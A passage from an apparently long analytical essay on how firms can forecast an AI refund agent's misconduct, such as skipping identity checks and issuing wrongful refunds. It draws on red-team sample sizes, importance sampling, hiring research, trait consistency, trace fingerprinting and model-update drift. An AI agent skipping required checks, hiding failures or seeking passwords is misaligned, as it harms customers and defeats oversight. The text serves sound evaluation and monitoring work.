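Firms can also look for failures through red-team evaluations, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kaur calculated how many independent attempts have to fail before the result supports a claim of safety. The table's second column gives the number needed for the 95% bound. The last two columns give the numbers needed to shift the odds by factors of 10 and 100 towards the model having half the stated rate.

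| Harm rate in question | 95% bound | Odds shift by 10 | Odds shift by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The required shift depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts out undecided and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the last column applies.

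AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to support a claim that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time. It is far too small to support a claim of less than 0.1%, because a model with a 0.1% rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on the whole set. Comparing two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts for each model, by the formula used above for the refund agent.

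These numbers apply to fixed lists of prompts. A skilled red team that adapts its approach can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to give as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The evaluator therefore has to measure the team's success rates against models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur finds that developers almost never report these rates. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last.

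A red team could pose as dishonest customers of the refund firm and measure how often a skipped check lets them through. This would replace part of the 5% with much better data. The firm would still need to know how many of its real customers are dishonest, which it can't learn by testing the agent.

Another approach is to alter the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* builds on importance sampling, which weights each of the altered model's failures by how likely the run is in the original model relative to the altered one. If 10% of the altered model's runs fail, and each failed run is 10,000 times less likely in the original, the original's failure rate is 0.001%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates from models with amplified failure rates and checks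 the results against direct counts. One of these counts found only 8 failures in 100,000 runs, which gives it a typical error of about 35%.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's probabilities, which a firm that rents its agent may not have. The estimate can also be badly wrong if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does. It may then miss most of the original's failures, or change sharply when one appears in the sample.

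## What research on human work found about past results and observed behaviour

Employers face a choice like the refund firm's when they forecast how well an applicant will work. They can look at what the applicant has achieved or watch the applicant perform a task. Psychologists have tested such methods since the first decade of the twentieth century, and *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarizes 85 years of their findings.

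Psychology students learn that past behavior is the best predictor of future behavior. This doesn't establish whether results or decisions are the better predictor, because both belong to the past. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, note that the rule usually comes with the caveat that past behavior may only reflect the many causes that keep a person's conduct steady. If so, the forecast may fail when one of those causes changes.

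### How researchers test a hiring method

In the ideal study, an employer scores every applicant, hires some of them, and later asks supervisors to rate their work. The researcher then correlates the scores with the ratings. Because this takes a long time, most researchers test people who already have the job and compare their scores with their current ratings. These studies are called concurrent and, strictly speaking, they don't forecast anything. They made up between 74% and 98% of the research in seven collections listed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

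The raw correlation is usually too low, partly because supervisors disagree about who is good. Researchers therefore divide by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

In a large set of American studies, scores on a test of general mental ability correlated with job performance ratings at 0.28. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, correcting for their measurement error gives a correlation of 0.28/√0.60 = 0.36. Some researchers prefer a reliability of 0.52, but Sackett and colleagues found that using that value raises the estimates by only about 0.02 on average.

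The other problem is that nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have worked. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the scores of its employees lie close together, and the test appears to matter less than it did among the applicants. Statisticians call this range restriction. To correct for it, they need U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. If r is the correlation after the first correction, then

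corrected correlation = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With r = 0.36 and U = 1.5, this gives about 0.50. John Hunter used the same value of U in his analysis of the American data and got 0.51, the figure that Schmidt and Hunter published for tests of mental ability.

### The dispute over rejected applicants

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but not the values researchers use for U. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, U is 1.67. In a concurrent study, however, the employees were usually hired by another method, such as an interview. If interview scores and test scores correlate at 0.5 and the employer hires the top half on the interview, U for the test is only about 1.09.

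Reviewers had often calculated a large U from the few studies with applicant data and applied it to all the others. One European review of ability tests had U values for only 20 of its 120 studies, and about 78% of the studies had tested current employees. The two corrections together raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. Hunter's value of 1.5 is also hard to believe, because employers would have had to hire people by a method that correlated with the test at 0.8 or more. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a U of 1.06.

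Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they could not find a trustworthy U, the ratio used to make that correction, and their estimate for ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that this underestimates the amount of range restriction. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the revised list includes corrections for some selection methods but not others, so a difference between two methods may come from the correction. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, instead doubts that corrected figures should be used for hiring at all.

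Sackett and colleagues had also recalculated their estimates using the most severe range restriction they thought plausible for concurrent studies, and none rose by more than 0.04. If they are right about what is plausible, resolving the dispute could reverse the order of two methods with similar scores, but it could not make a weak method look like a strong one.

### Four methods compared

A work sample is a hands-on test of part of the job, such as repairing defective electric motors. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers by fixed rules. Biographical data are answers to questions about a person's past, such as which offices they held in student organizations.

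| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Chance that the better-scoring of two applicants does the job better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Biographical data, questions chosen by statistics | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Biographical data, questions chosen by theory | – | 0.22 | 57% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

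The last column converts the revised correlation r into the probability that the higher scorer of two people also performs better. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and even the best method here is wrong about more than a third of pairs.

The disputed correction matters most for the structured interview. The figure for work samples fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced an old estimate with a newer analysis of 54 studies. For experience, they looked at what people had done before being hired, which is what an employer wants to know about. The old figure came mostly from comparing people already in the job who had longer and shorter service.

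The correlations also vary between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues expect the correlation for structured interviews to fall below 0.18 in one workplace in ten, while for work samples they expect it to fall below 0.21 equally often. A cautious employer could therefore reasonably prefer work samples, even though their average correlation is lower.

Comparisons between separate bodies of research can be badly wrong. At an assessment center, assessors watch candidates take part in group discussions and business games over one or several days. In separate analyses, ability tests had a validity of 0.51 and assessment centers 0.37. Sackett and colleagues report that when researchers looked only at studies in which the same people had taken both and received the same performance ratings, the validity was 0.22 for ability tests and 0.44 for assessment centers. The earlier studies of ability tests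 had mostly measured how well people did their core tasks, whereas the studies of assessment centers had used a broader measure of job performance.

This is some evidence that watching people work helps predict their performance, but it is not a clean test because most assessment centers also give candidates an intelligence test. The finding is still a strong reason to compare two predictors on the same workers with the same measure of success.

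### Signs and samples of behavior

In *Signs, Samples, and Criteria* (1968), Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished between signs and samples in hiring. A sign is evidence of an underlying trait that should help a person do the job, such as a score on an intelligence test. A sample is behavior that resembles the job. They thought that psychologists relied too heavily on signs and should look for consistency between what applicants do now and what the job would require them to do.

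Sackett and colleagues found that samples of a person's behaviour tend to predict job performance well. Their four strongest methods were all specific to the job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, biographical data with statistically chosen questions, and work samples. The advantage over less specific methods is sometimes small. Work samples had a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, compared with 0.31 for ability tests.

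The distinction between signs and samples is different from the one between results and decisions, because an assessor can score a work sample on either. In a motor-repair test, for example, the assessor can score whether the motor runs, which is an outcome, or how the applicant went about the repair, which is behaviour. The published figures for work samples therefore can't show which way of scoring predicts better. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a work sample is a fresh test of the current version.

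A structured interview may ask applicants what they did in the past or what they would do in an imagined case, so the employer hears about their conduct but doesn't observe it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be its answers to questions about its own habits. The high score for interviews is therefore not evidence that reading an agent's traces would predict its conduct.

Biographical data mix achievements with activities and circumstances, and some of the questions are signs. In 18 studies, researchers scored the same set of questions in two ways. Scoring answers by how they had related to performance predicted performance better than scoring them by a theory of what should matter. For the refund firm, this suggests choosing precursors by whether they came before wrongful refunds, even if other decisions look worse. The firm would need far more than six wrongful refunds to do this well.

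### Years of service and records of results

Unlike a track record, years of experience show only how long someone has worked and not, as Schmidt and Hunter point out, how well they did the job. The equivalent for an agent is the number of refunds it has handled, without the number that were wrongful.

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. Experience before hiring had a corrected correlation of 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with turnover. Counting only relevant experience raised the correlation with job performance to just 0.07. Experience predicted somewhat better when workers had just started a new job.

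People do learn from practice. Schmidt and Hunter cite an earlier study of workers with up to five years in a job, in which length of service had a correlation of 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and 0.47 with scores on a work sample. After about five years, more service brought little further improvement. An employer comparing applicants with eight and fifteen years' experience should therefore expect the extra seven years to add little.

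Job applications can be scored on the amount of an applicant's experience or on the quality of their past achievements. The point method gives a fixed number of points for items such as each year of experience or each relevant course. The behavioral consistency method asks applicants to describe their best relevant achievements, which assessors compare with examples of known quality. Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity of 0.11 for the point method and 0.45 for the behavioral consistency method.

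The 0.45 figure would be the best support for track records in this literature, but its basis is weak. Sackett and colleagues traced it to five studies in a technical report they could not obtain, and they left it out of their ranking. They also left out the job tryout, in which an employer hires people with little screening and judges them after six to eight months. Its score of 0.44 came from a report on the petroleum industry that gave almost no detail on how the tryouts worked. Research on hiring therefore gives good evidence that time served predicts poorly, but much less evidence about how well a proper record of results predicts.

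Even the behavioral consistency method has applicants choose and describe their own achievements. An auditor who counted all their successes and failures might forecast more or less accurately.

### Salespeople who become managers

Sales firms do keep a proper record of results. Benson, Li and Shue (2016), in *Can Promotion Tournaments Produce Bad Managers?*, studied 48,209 salespeople and 5,369 managers at 214 American firms. They knew each person's sales and who reported to whom, so they could see how salespeople did after promotion. They measured a manager's quality by how much the manager's subordinates sold, adjusting for differences between subordinates and for the firm's performance each month.

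Salespeople with twice the sales were 16% more likely to be promoted, relative to the base rate. But the best sellers tended to make worse managers. Among those promoted, having sold twice as much before promotion was associated with a 10% decline in each subordinate's sales.

The missing-applicants problem could again explain part of this. Suppose a firm promotes people who either sell a lot or lead well. Every weak seller it promotes would be a good leader, but some of the strong sellers would not be. Sales and leadership would then be negatively related among managers even if they were unrelated among salespeople as a whole.

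Benson and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in how many people a firm or industry was promoting. When there are many vacancies, some people who would otherwise have missed out become managers, and their results help show how people who weren't promoted might have done. After this adjustment, higher sales still predicted worse management.

When salespeople became managers, a simple measure of how they had worked predicted their performance in the new job better than the results that firms valued most. Those who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues made better managers, though firms were no more likely to promote them once the researchers controlled for trends within each firm. The firms already had the number of collaborators in their sales records.

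The published version, *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), used data from 131 firms and reached the same conclusion. The Peter principle is the half-serious idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle Tested* (2019) describes the paper's main result as showing that the higher managers' earlier sales were, the less valuable they were as managers.

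A sales record may still predict future sales well, but the firms used it both to reward past work and to forecast a different kind of work. The 2016 draft estimated that choosing the best potential managers instead could raise subordinates' sales by up to 30%. The firms' approach was not necessarily a mistake, though, since the prospect of promotion may encourage everyone to sell more.

### Star analysts who change firms

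A record can also become a weaker predictor when someone does the same job for a new employer. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied stock analysts who had won a place in an industry ranking and then changed employers. They reported that the analysts' performance fell immediately after the move and stayed lower for at least five years.

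Performance declined most among analysts who moved alone or to firms with weaker resources. Those who moved between similar firms did worse for two years, while those who joined stronger firms or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

Some decline would be normal after any unusually good year, because a high ranking is partly luck. But luck alone should produce the same decline in analysts who move alone and those who bring a team. The difference between the two groups suggests that each star's record depended partly on colleagues and the firm. An AI agent's results similarly depend on the whole version, including the scaffold, so a firm that moves only the model to a new scaffold may get worse results than it expected.

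The study does not show that observing the analysts at work would have produced a better forecast. An observer might have credited them with skills that depended on their colleagues. To predict the decline, an employer would have needed to know which parts of the work relied on people who were staying behind.

### Surgeons on video

The most direct evidence for watching decisions comes from surgery. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2013), John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one video of a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with complication rates from a registry of 10,343 patients, adjusted for the risk of each patient's operation.

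The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications and 0.26% died, compared with 5.2% and 0.05% among patients of the highest-rated quarter. The surgeons chose which video to send and presumably didn't send their worst, but ratings of a single operation still distinguished surgeons with high complication and death rates from those with low ones.

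Ratings like these are most useful when harm is rare. By the formula used earlier for the refund agent, distinguishing complication rates of 14.5% and 5.2% would take about 125 operations by each of two surgeons. Distinguishing the two death rates would take about 4,300 each, more than most surgeons could perform in a reasonable trial.

The study included only twenty surgeons, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how often they operated. The registry also covered operations from before the videos, so the study found a correlation between skill and complications but did not make a true forecast. Nor did it test whether the ratings would add any information to a surgeon's earlier complication rate. A hospital with several hundred outcomes for each surgeon might learn little more about ordinary complications from a video.

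The raters were also experts in the operation they were watching, and they knew which movements were dangerous because surgeons had spent decades learning from outcomes. A firm reading an agent's traces may have no comparable knowledge of which steps lead to harm.

### Are people consistent?

All these methods assume that people have fairly stable tendencies. The psychologist Walter Mischel questioned this in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed studies that had measured the same supposed trait in different situations, and found correlations seldom much above 0.30. For example, someone's honesty in an exam may be a poor predictor of their honesty at cards.

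Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that one occasion is simply a poor measurement. When he averaged people's behavior over more and more occasions, the averages became very stable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average shows why. If single occasions correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of k occasions should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

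A small consistency in behaviour is hard to see in single events but clear in averages. If the correlation between single occasions is r = 0.2, the correlation between the averages of two sets of occasions is 0.71 with 10 occasions in each set and 0.83 with 20.

But an average predicts another average much better than it predicts the next event. With r = 0.2, the average of 20 occasions correlates only 0.41 with one new occasion, and adding more past occasions cannot raise this above √0.2 = 0.45. Mischel and Epstein could therefore both be right. The refund firm may be able to forecast next month's rate of skipped checks accurately and still have little idea whether the agent will skip the check for the next customer.

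Epstein's argument from averages also had a gap, which Mischel and Philip Peake pointed out in 1982. Someone can behave the same way in the same situation week after week without behaving that way elsewhere. For example, a student may always hand in essays on time but always miss appointments. Observing more of the student's essay deadlines improves the forecast for essays but does little to improve the forecast for appointments.

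In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that what stays stable in a person is often a pattern of the form "if this situation, then that behavior". Their evidence included long observation of children at a summer camp. Some children regularly became aggressive when an adult warned them, others when another child approached them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average but in quite different situations.

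Such patterns matter when the mix of situations changes. Suppose two refund agents each skip the identity check in 8% of cases. The first skips it equally often for every type of customer. The second skips it for 40% of impatient customers, who make up a fifth of the total, and never for anyone else. If the share of impatient customers doubles, the first agent's rate stays at 8% and the second's rises to 16%. To predict this, the firm would have to compare the agents' traces by type of customer.

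Hiring research offers modest support for taking the situation into account. Sackett and colleagues estimated that conscientiousness questionnaires had a validity of 0.19 overall, but 0.25 when the questions were specifically about conduct at work. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the gap may also have other causes.

### What carries over to software agents

The correlations found in people do not apply directly to AI agents. They describe how people differ from one another, and there is no reason to expect a work sample to predict an agent's conduct with a correlation of exactly 0.33. The methods apply better, and some are easier to use with agents.

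A firm can directly measure how much an agent's conduct varies by giving it the same simulated refund request a hundred times, resetting the account and the customer's messages each time. This isn't possible with a surgeon, because each operation changes the patient. The firm can also give identical requests to several agents, which rules out harder customers as the reason one does worse.

The problem of rejected applicants largely disappears too. An employer never learns how the people it turned away would have done, but the firm can run a version it decided not to deploy on the same test cases as the version it chose. It can then see whether its selection score would have predicted the results, without having to guess U. This only works for conduct that a simulation can reproduce, and the rejected version will still have no record with real customers.

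A thousand copies of version B may handle a thousand times as many requests, and the firm can learn a lot about B's error rate from them. But because the copies are not different workers, they provide almost no evidence about whether agents with high skip rates generally cause more wrongful refunds than agents with low ones. The firm has only two versions to compare, whereas Birkmeyer's team had 20 surgeons with which to study that kind of question.

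An agent without a memory does not learn from its work as people do in their first years in a job. Its old results may therefore stay relevant for longer than a new employee's, if its version and customers stay the same.

The supplier may not leave the version the same, though. A surgeon who does well on video in May will have the same training and much the same hands in June, but an agent's supplier can replace the model overnight and keep the name, tools and instructions. The firm then has a different model in familiar surroundings, whereas the star analysts took the same skills into new surroundings.

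## Whether an agent's tendencies persist across tasks and model updates

Most of what the firm knows about its refund agent comes from past customers and from version A. That knowledge helps it forecast version B's work only if the agent's tendencies persist across customers and versions. The agent must also respond consistently when the same request is repeated, because an agent that handles it differently every time is hard to predict.

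### The same request ten times

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

One of Yagubyan's measures compares the order in which two runs used their tools:

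similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one tool. If one run looks up the customer, reads the orders and sends a refund, and another skips reading the orders, the two sequences differ by one edit. The longer sequence has three steps, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A second measure compares the arguments, the details an agent passes to a tool, such as names, dates and search terms. It divides the number of arguments the two runs share by the number of distinct arguments across both.

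Agents repeated their procedure more consistently than the details. Similarity averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, and the final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent, with a similarity of 0.71 for tool order, while the other five models scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Similarity was lower on these than on the other tasks, at 0.79 versus 0.89 for tool order and 0.52 versus 0.72 for arguments. The choice of model had no statistically significant effect on the arguments. A firm comparing two versions should therefore check that both received equally clear customer requests, or the version with the vaguer requests will look less consistent than it is.

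When two runs of the same task diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most variation by checking only those steps. However, the runs were short, averaging 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so there were few later steps at which they could diverge. The figure could be much lower for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

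Where tool order was very regular (a similarity of at least 0.90), 90% of the runs were correct, compared with 61% elsewhere. The regularity of the tool arguments was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in them is harmless, but I would not extend that conclusion to refunds.

In the tablet return, the blocked and successful commands used the same tool and differed only in where the money would go. The comparison of tool order also has weaknesses. It did not control for task difficulty, which explained much of a similar gap in Mehta's study, and the marking scheme required agents to use particular tools.

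### Filtering for habits that belong to the model

Repeating a procedure on one task does not show that an agent has a general habit. Zhao and colleagues looked for such habits in 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks. They dropped runs that were too short or otherwise unsuitable, and kept at most 30 from each combination of model, task and scaffold. That left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 50 scaffolds and 12 types of task.

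Of the 318 features used to describe each trajectory, 211 concern actions. A language model labelled every step with categories such as planning, reasoning and executing, and a program then calculated figures such as how often planning followed an evaluation. The other 107 features concern wording, such as the share of words like "we" or "never".

A model may seem to plan a lot only because its scaffold prompts it to. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated and subtracted the average effect of each task type and each scaffold on every feature. They then applied three filters in turn.

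| Filter | What a feature has to show | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's runs on one type of task have similar averages | Corrected correlation of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Models that score high on one type of task tend to score high on others | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Discrimination | Models differ from one another | 10% of the variance lies between models | 79 |

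A feature fails on stability if a few odd runs determine its average. It fails on consistency if, for example, a model is wordy with customers but terse when it writes code. It fails on discrimination if nearly all models behave alike, because no one can then use it to choose between them.

The second filter matters most for forecasting. About a third of the features that were stable within a type of task (61 of 179) failed to carry over to other types, even though the threshold was a correlation of only 0.3. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 because correlations between people's behavior in different situations rarely exceed it, the finding that started the debate over human consistency. By the formula used above for hiring methods, a correlation of 0.3 means that the model that scores higher of two on a feature in one type of task will also score higher in another about 60% of the time. Some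 features were much more consistent, such as the share of an agent's behavior spent on reflection, which had an average correlation of 0.71 between types of task, or about 75% by the same formula. The frequency of the word "we" was equally consistent.

The third threshold is also modest. A feature can pass it even when 90% of the remaining variation is between runs of the same model. Such a feature may describe a model's average over hundreds of runs quite well but be of little use for predicting its next run.

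### Six traits, mostly of style

Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together across models, to derive six traits. The last two columns of the table show how each trait correlates with a model's success rate and release date.

| Trait | What a high score means | Success | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | 0.38 | 0.42 |
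| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "please" and "thanks" | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking in cheerful phrases | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The trait names can be misleading, since a "responsible" model in this sense is courteous but may still send a refund to the wrong card. None of the six traits covers whether an agent skips required checks, hides a failure or breaks a rule. Those tendencies may also persist across tasks, but persistence in style is only weak evidence that they do.

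The traits do not depend on any single type of task. Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type each time, and the planful and deliberate traits reappeared almost unchanged in every run. The absolutist trait was the least stable.

The labels used to measure the planful and deliberate traits are a bigger worry. A person labelled 56 of the steps that the language model had labelled, and agreement between the two was low (κ = 0.30 over all categories and 0.22 for planning). These two traits may therefore partly reflect how the labelling model reacts to different writing styles. The other four traits avoid this problem because they come from counting words.

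Asking the models about themselves would not have revealed these traits. Zhao and colleagues compared the traits with the models' answers to a questionnaire on the "Big Five" dimensions of human personality. Extraversion should match the energetic trait, but the correlation was 0.07. Across all pairs, the correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

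The correlation of 0.38 between planfulness and success means that planfulness accounts for about 14% of the variation in success between models. Zhao and colleagues write that planfulness directly aids success, but a comparison between models can't establish that, because newer models plan more and are also more capable for many other reasons. The correlation also doesn't show whether a particular model does better in the runs where it plans more, which is what a firm reading one agent's traces would want to know.

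### Recognizing a model by its work

If models have lasting habits, a trace should be enough to identify the model that produced it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) tested this with coding agents working on SWE-bench. The method reduces each run to a sequence of actions, such as searching, reading, editing and testing, and trains a classifier to identify the agent. The classifier was right for 85.7% of new runs, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy barely changed on tasks it had not seen, so it had learned the agents' habits rather than just memorizing the tasks.

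Some agents were much easier to recognize than others. The scaffold Agentless follows a fixed procedure and averaged 13 steps whether it succeeded or failed, which makes it almost unmistakable. The classifier often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, which ran in the same scaffold.

Oderinwale also measured how far apart two agents' habits are. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both agents choose each action equally often and 1 if they have no actions in common:

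divergence(a, b) = H(average of a and b) − ½ × [H(a) + H(b)]

H is entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its choices over more kinds of action.

| Agents compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A model and another model trained on its runs | 0.250 |
| Models of one family from different generations | 0.518 |
| One model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

Changing the scaffold altered an agent's habits about as much as switching to another generation of the same model family. It also changed the results. Claude 3.5 fixed 23.9% of the bugs when run in SWE-agent and 40.7% when run in Agentless. This comparison covers a single pair of scaffolds, and Agentless is unusually rigid, so an ordinary change of scaffold may matter less.

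The two models with the most similar habits, SWE-agent-LM-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had different developers. SWE-agent-LM-32B started as a Qwen model, but its developers trained it on runs by Claude. A firm deciding which old records are relevant to a new model may learn more from the model's training than from its name.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, identified models from habits closer to those the refund firm cares about. They used six short coding tasks to see whether an agent checks its own work, how it reacts when a test run fails for a temporary reason, and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions. Among 24 recent models, they identified the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the scaffold. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

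These results show that habits of checking and recovery are distinctive and repeatable, but not that they carry over to other work. Wang and colleagues built and tested the reference profiles on the same six tasks, and they built separate profiles for each scaffold.

A more immediate use of the method is to detect when a supplier replaces a model without saying so. By running a few standard tasks every week, a firm could notice the switch before it adds many of the new model's cases to the old one's record. The results would not be proof, because when Wang and colleagues included models for which they had no profile, their method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on known and unknown models) was only about 80%.

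### Whether rankings carry over

An agent's results, like its habits, may transfer imperfectly from one test to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organizers ranked entries on a public test and then on a hidden one. The two rankings correlated at 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and at −0.13 for execution, across 13 teams.

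The second figure is only suggestive, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is firmer, but the average score still fell by 11.3 points on the hidden test. An observer could have predicted roughly which agents would do well while overestimating the scores of nearly all of them.

Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of six benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. The features that passed Zhao's filters had correlations across tasks of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, partly because the filtering removed every feature below 0.3, but they give no reason to think that results generally carry over better or worse than habits.

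Part of the explanation lies in what the ranking is meant to rank. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks and separated lasting differences between agents from differences that depend on the particular tasks or scaffold. They define

reliability = variance from lasting differences / (variance from lasting differences + variance from everything else that can alter the ranking)

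Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. A benchmark can therefore rank complete systems consistently on tasks of the same kind but poorly predict how their models would rank in other scaffolds.

Adding tasks does little to help. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

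V / (V + S/n)

where V is the variance from lasting differences between models, S is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. The second term shrinks only if the evaluator tries more scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. Variety helps more. For rankings meant to hold across different kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

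The refund firm needs an actual error rate, and error rates seem to carry over to new settings less reliably than rankings do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) estimates agents' full benchmark scores from a subset of the tasks. With the best choice of tasks, the estimated and true rankings correlated at 0.90 or more, even for agents in scaffolds not used to fit the method. But for those agents, the share of the variation in scores that the estimates explained fell from 90% to 65%. On one benchmark, the estimates were less accurate than giving every agent the average score. A firm can therefore be more confident about which of two agents will make fewer errors than about what either agent's error rate will be.

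Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents on all but one type of equipment, checking whether the ranking holds for the type left out, and repeating this for each type. The firm could do the same with types of refund. If a forecast based on card payments fails for gift cards, the firm has little reason to trust it for payment types not yet tested.

### What an update changes

The correlations with release date show that newer models tend to plan more and use less courteous and less cheerful language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards terse, plan-driven behavior. The trends span many developers, so they don't show how much a particular update changes a model's style. The scores for individual models, measured in standard deviations from the average model, give a better idea.

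| Update | Planful | Deliberate | Talkative | Energetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.19 to 1.98 | −0.74 to −1.07 | −0.57 to 0.46 | 1.18 to −0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.08 to −1.16 | 0.73 to −1.39 | −1.85 to −2.22 |
| GLM-5.1 to 5.2 | 0.74 to 1.10 | −0.02 to 0.09 | 0.43 to 0.54 | −1.40 to −1.38 |

GLM hardly changed between versions. Claude Sonnet's planfulness score rose from slightly above average to the highest of any model, and it lost most of its cheerful narration. GPT kept its planfulness but became much less deliberate and talkative. All three were minor updates by version number, so version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model's tendencies change.

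Kang and colleagues found similarly uneven effects on rule compliance, with some model replacements making a measurable difference and others not. But failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. They estimated the difference between GLM and DeepSeek at 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.5. That may be precise enough for a conduct problem that occurs in 6% of cases, but it is far too imprecise for wrongful refunds, which occurred in 0.2% of version A's cases.

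They also told each of the three models that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not. This had no measurable effect on any model's compliance, so an operator can't make an old model's record apply to a new one by asking the new model to behave the same way.

Some updates change only an agent's instructions, not its model. Many agents use skill files, which are text files that explain how to do a particular job. People or the agents themselves may edit these files often. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) tried to measure whether an edit makes an agent more inclined to seek sensitive data, such as passwords.

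They took 63 public skill files and wrote altered versions that clearly raised or lowered this tendency, which gave 68 pairs. Each pair received a label from −1 to 1. An embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, converted both files. Leshin and colleagues subtracted the old list from the new one, scaled the difference to a standard length, and fitted a formula that turns it into a score:

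score = (scaled difference × learned weights, added up) + constant

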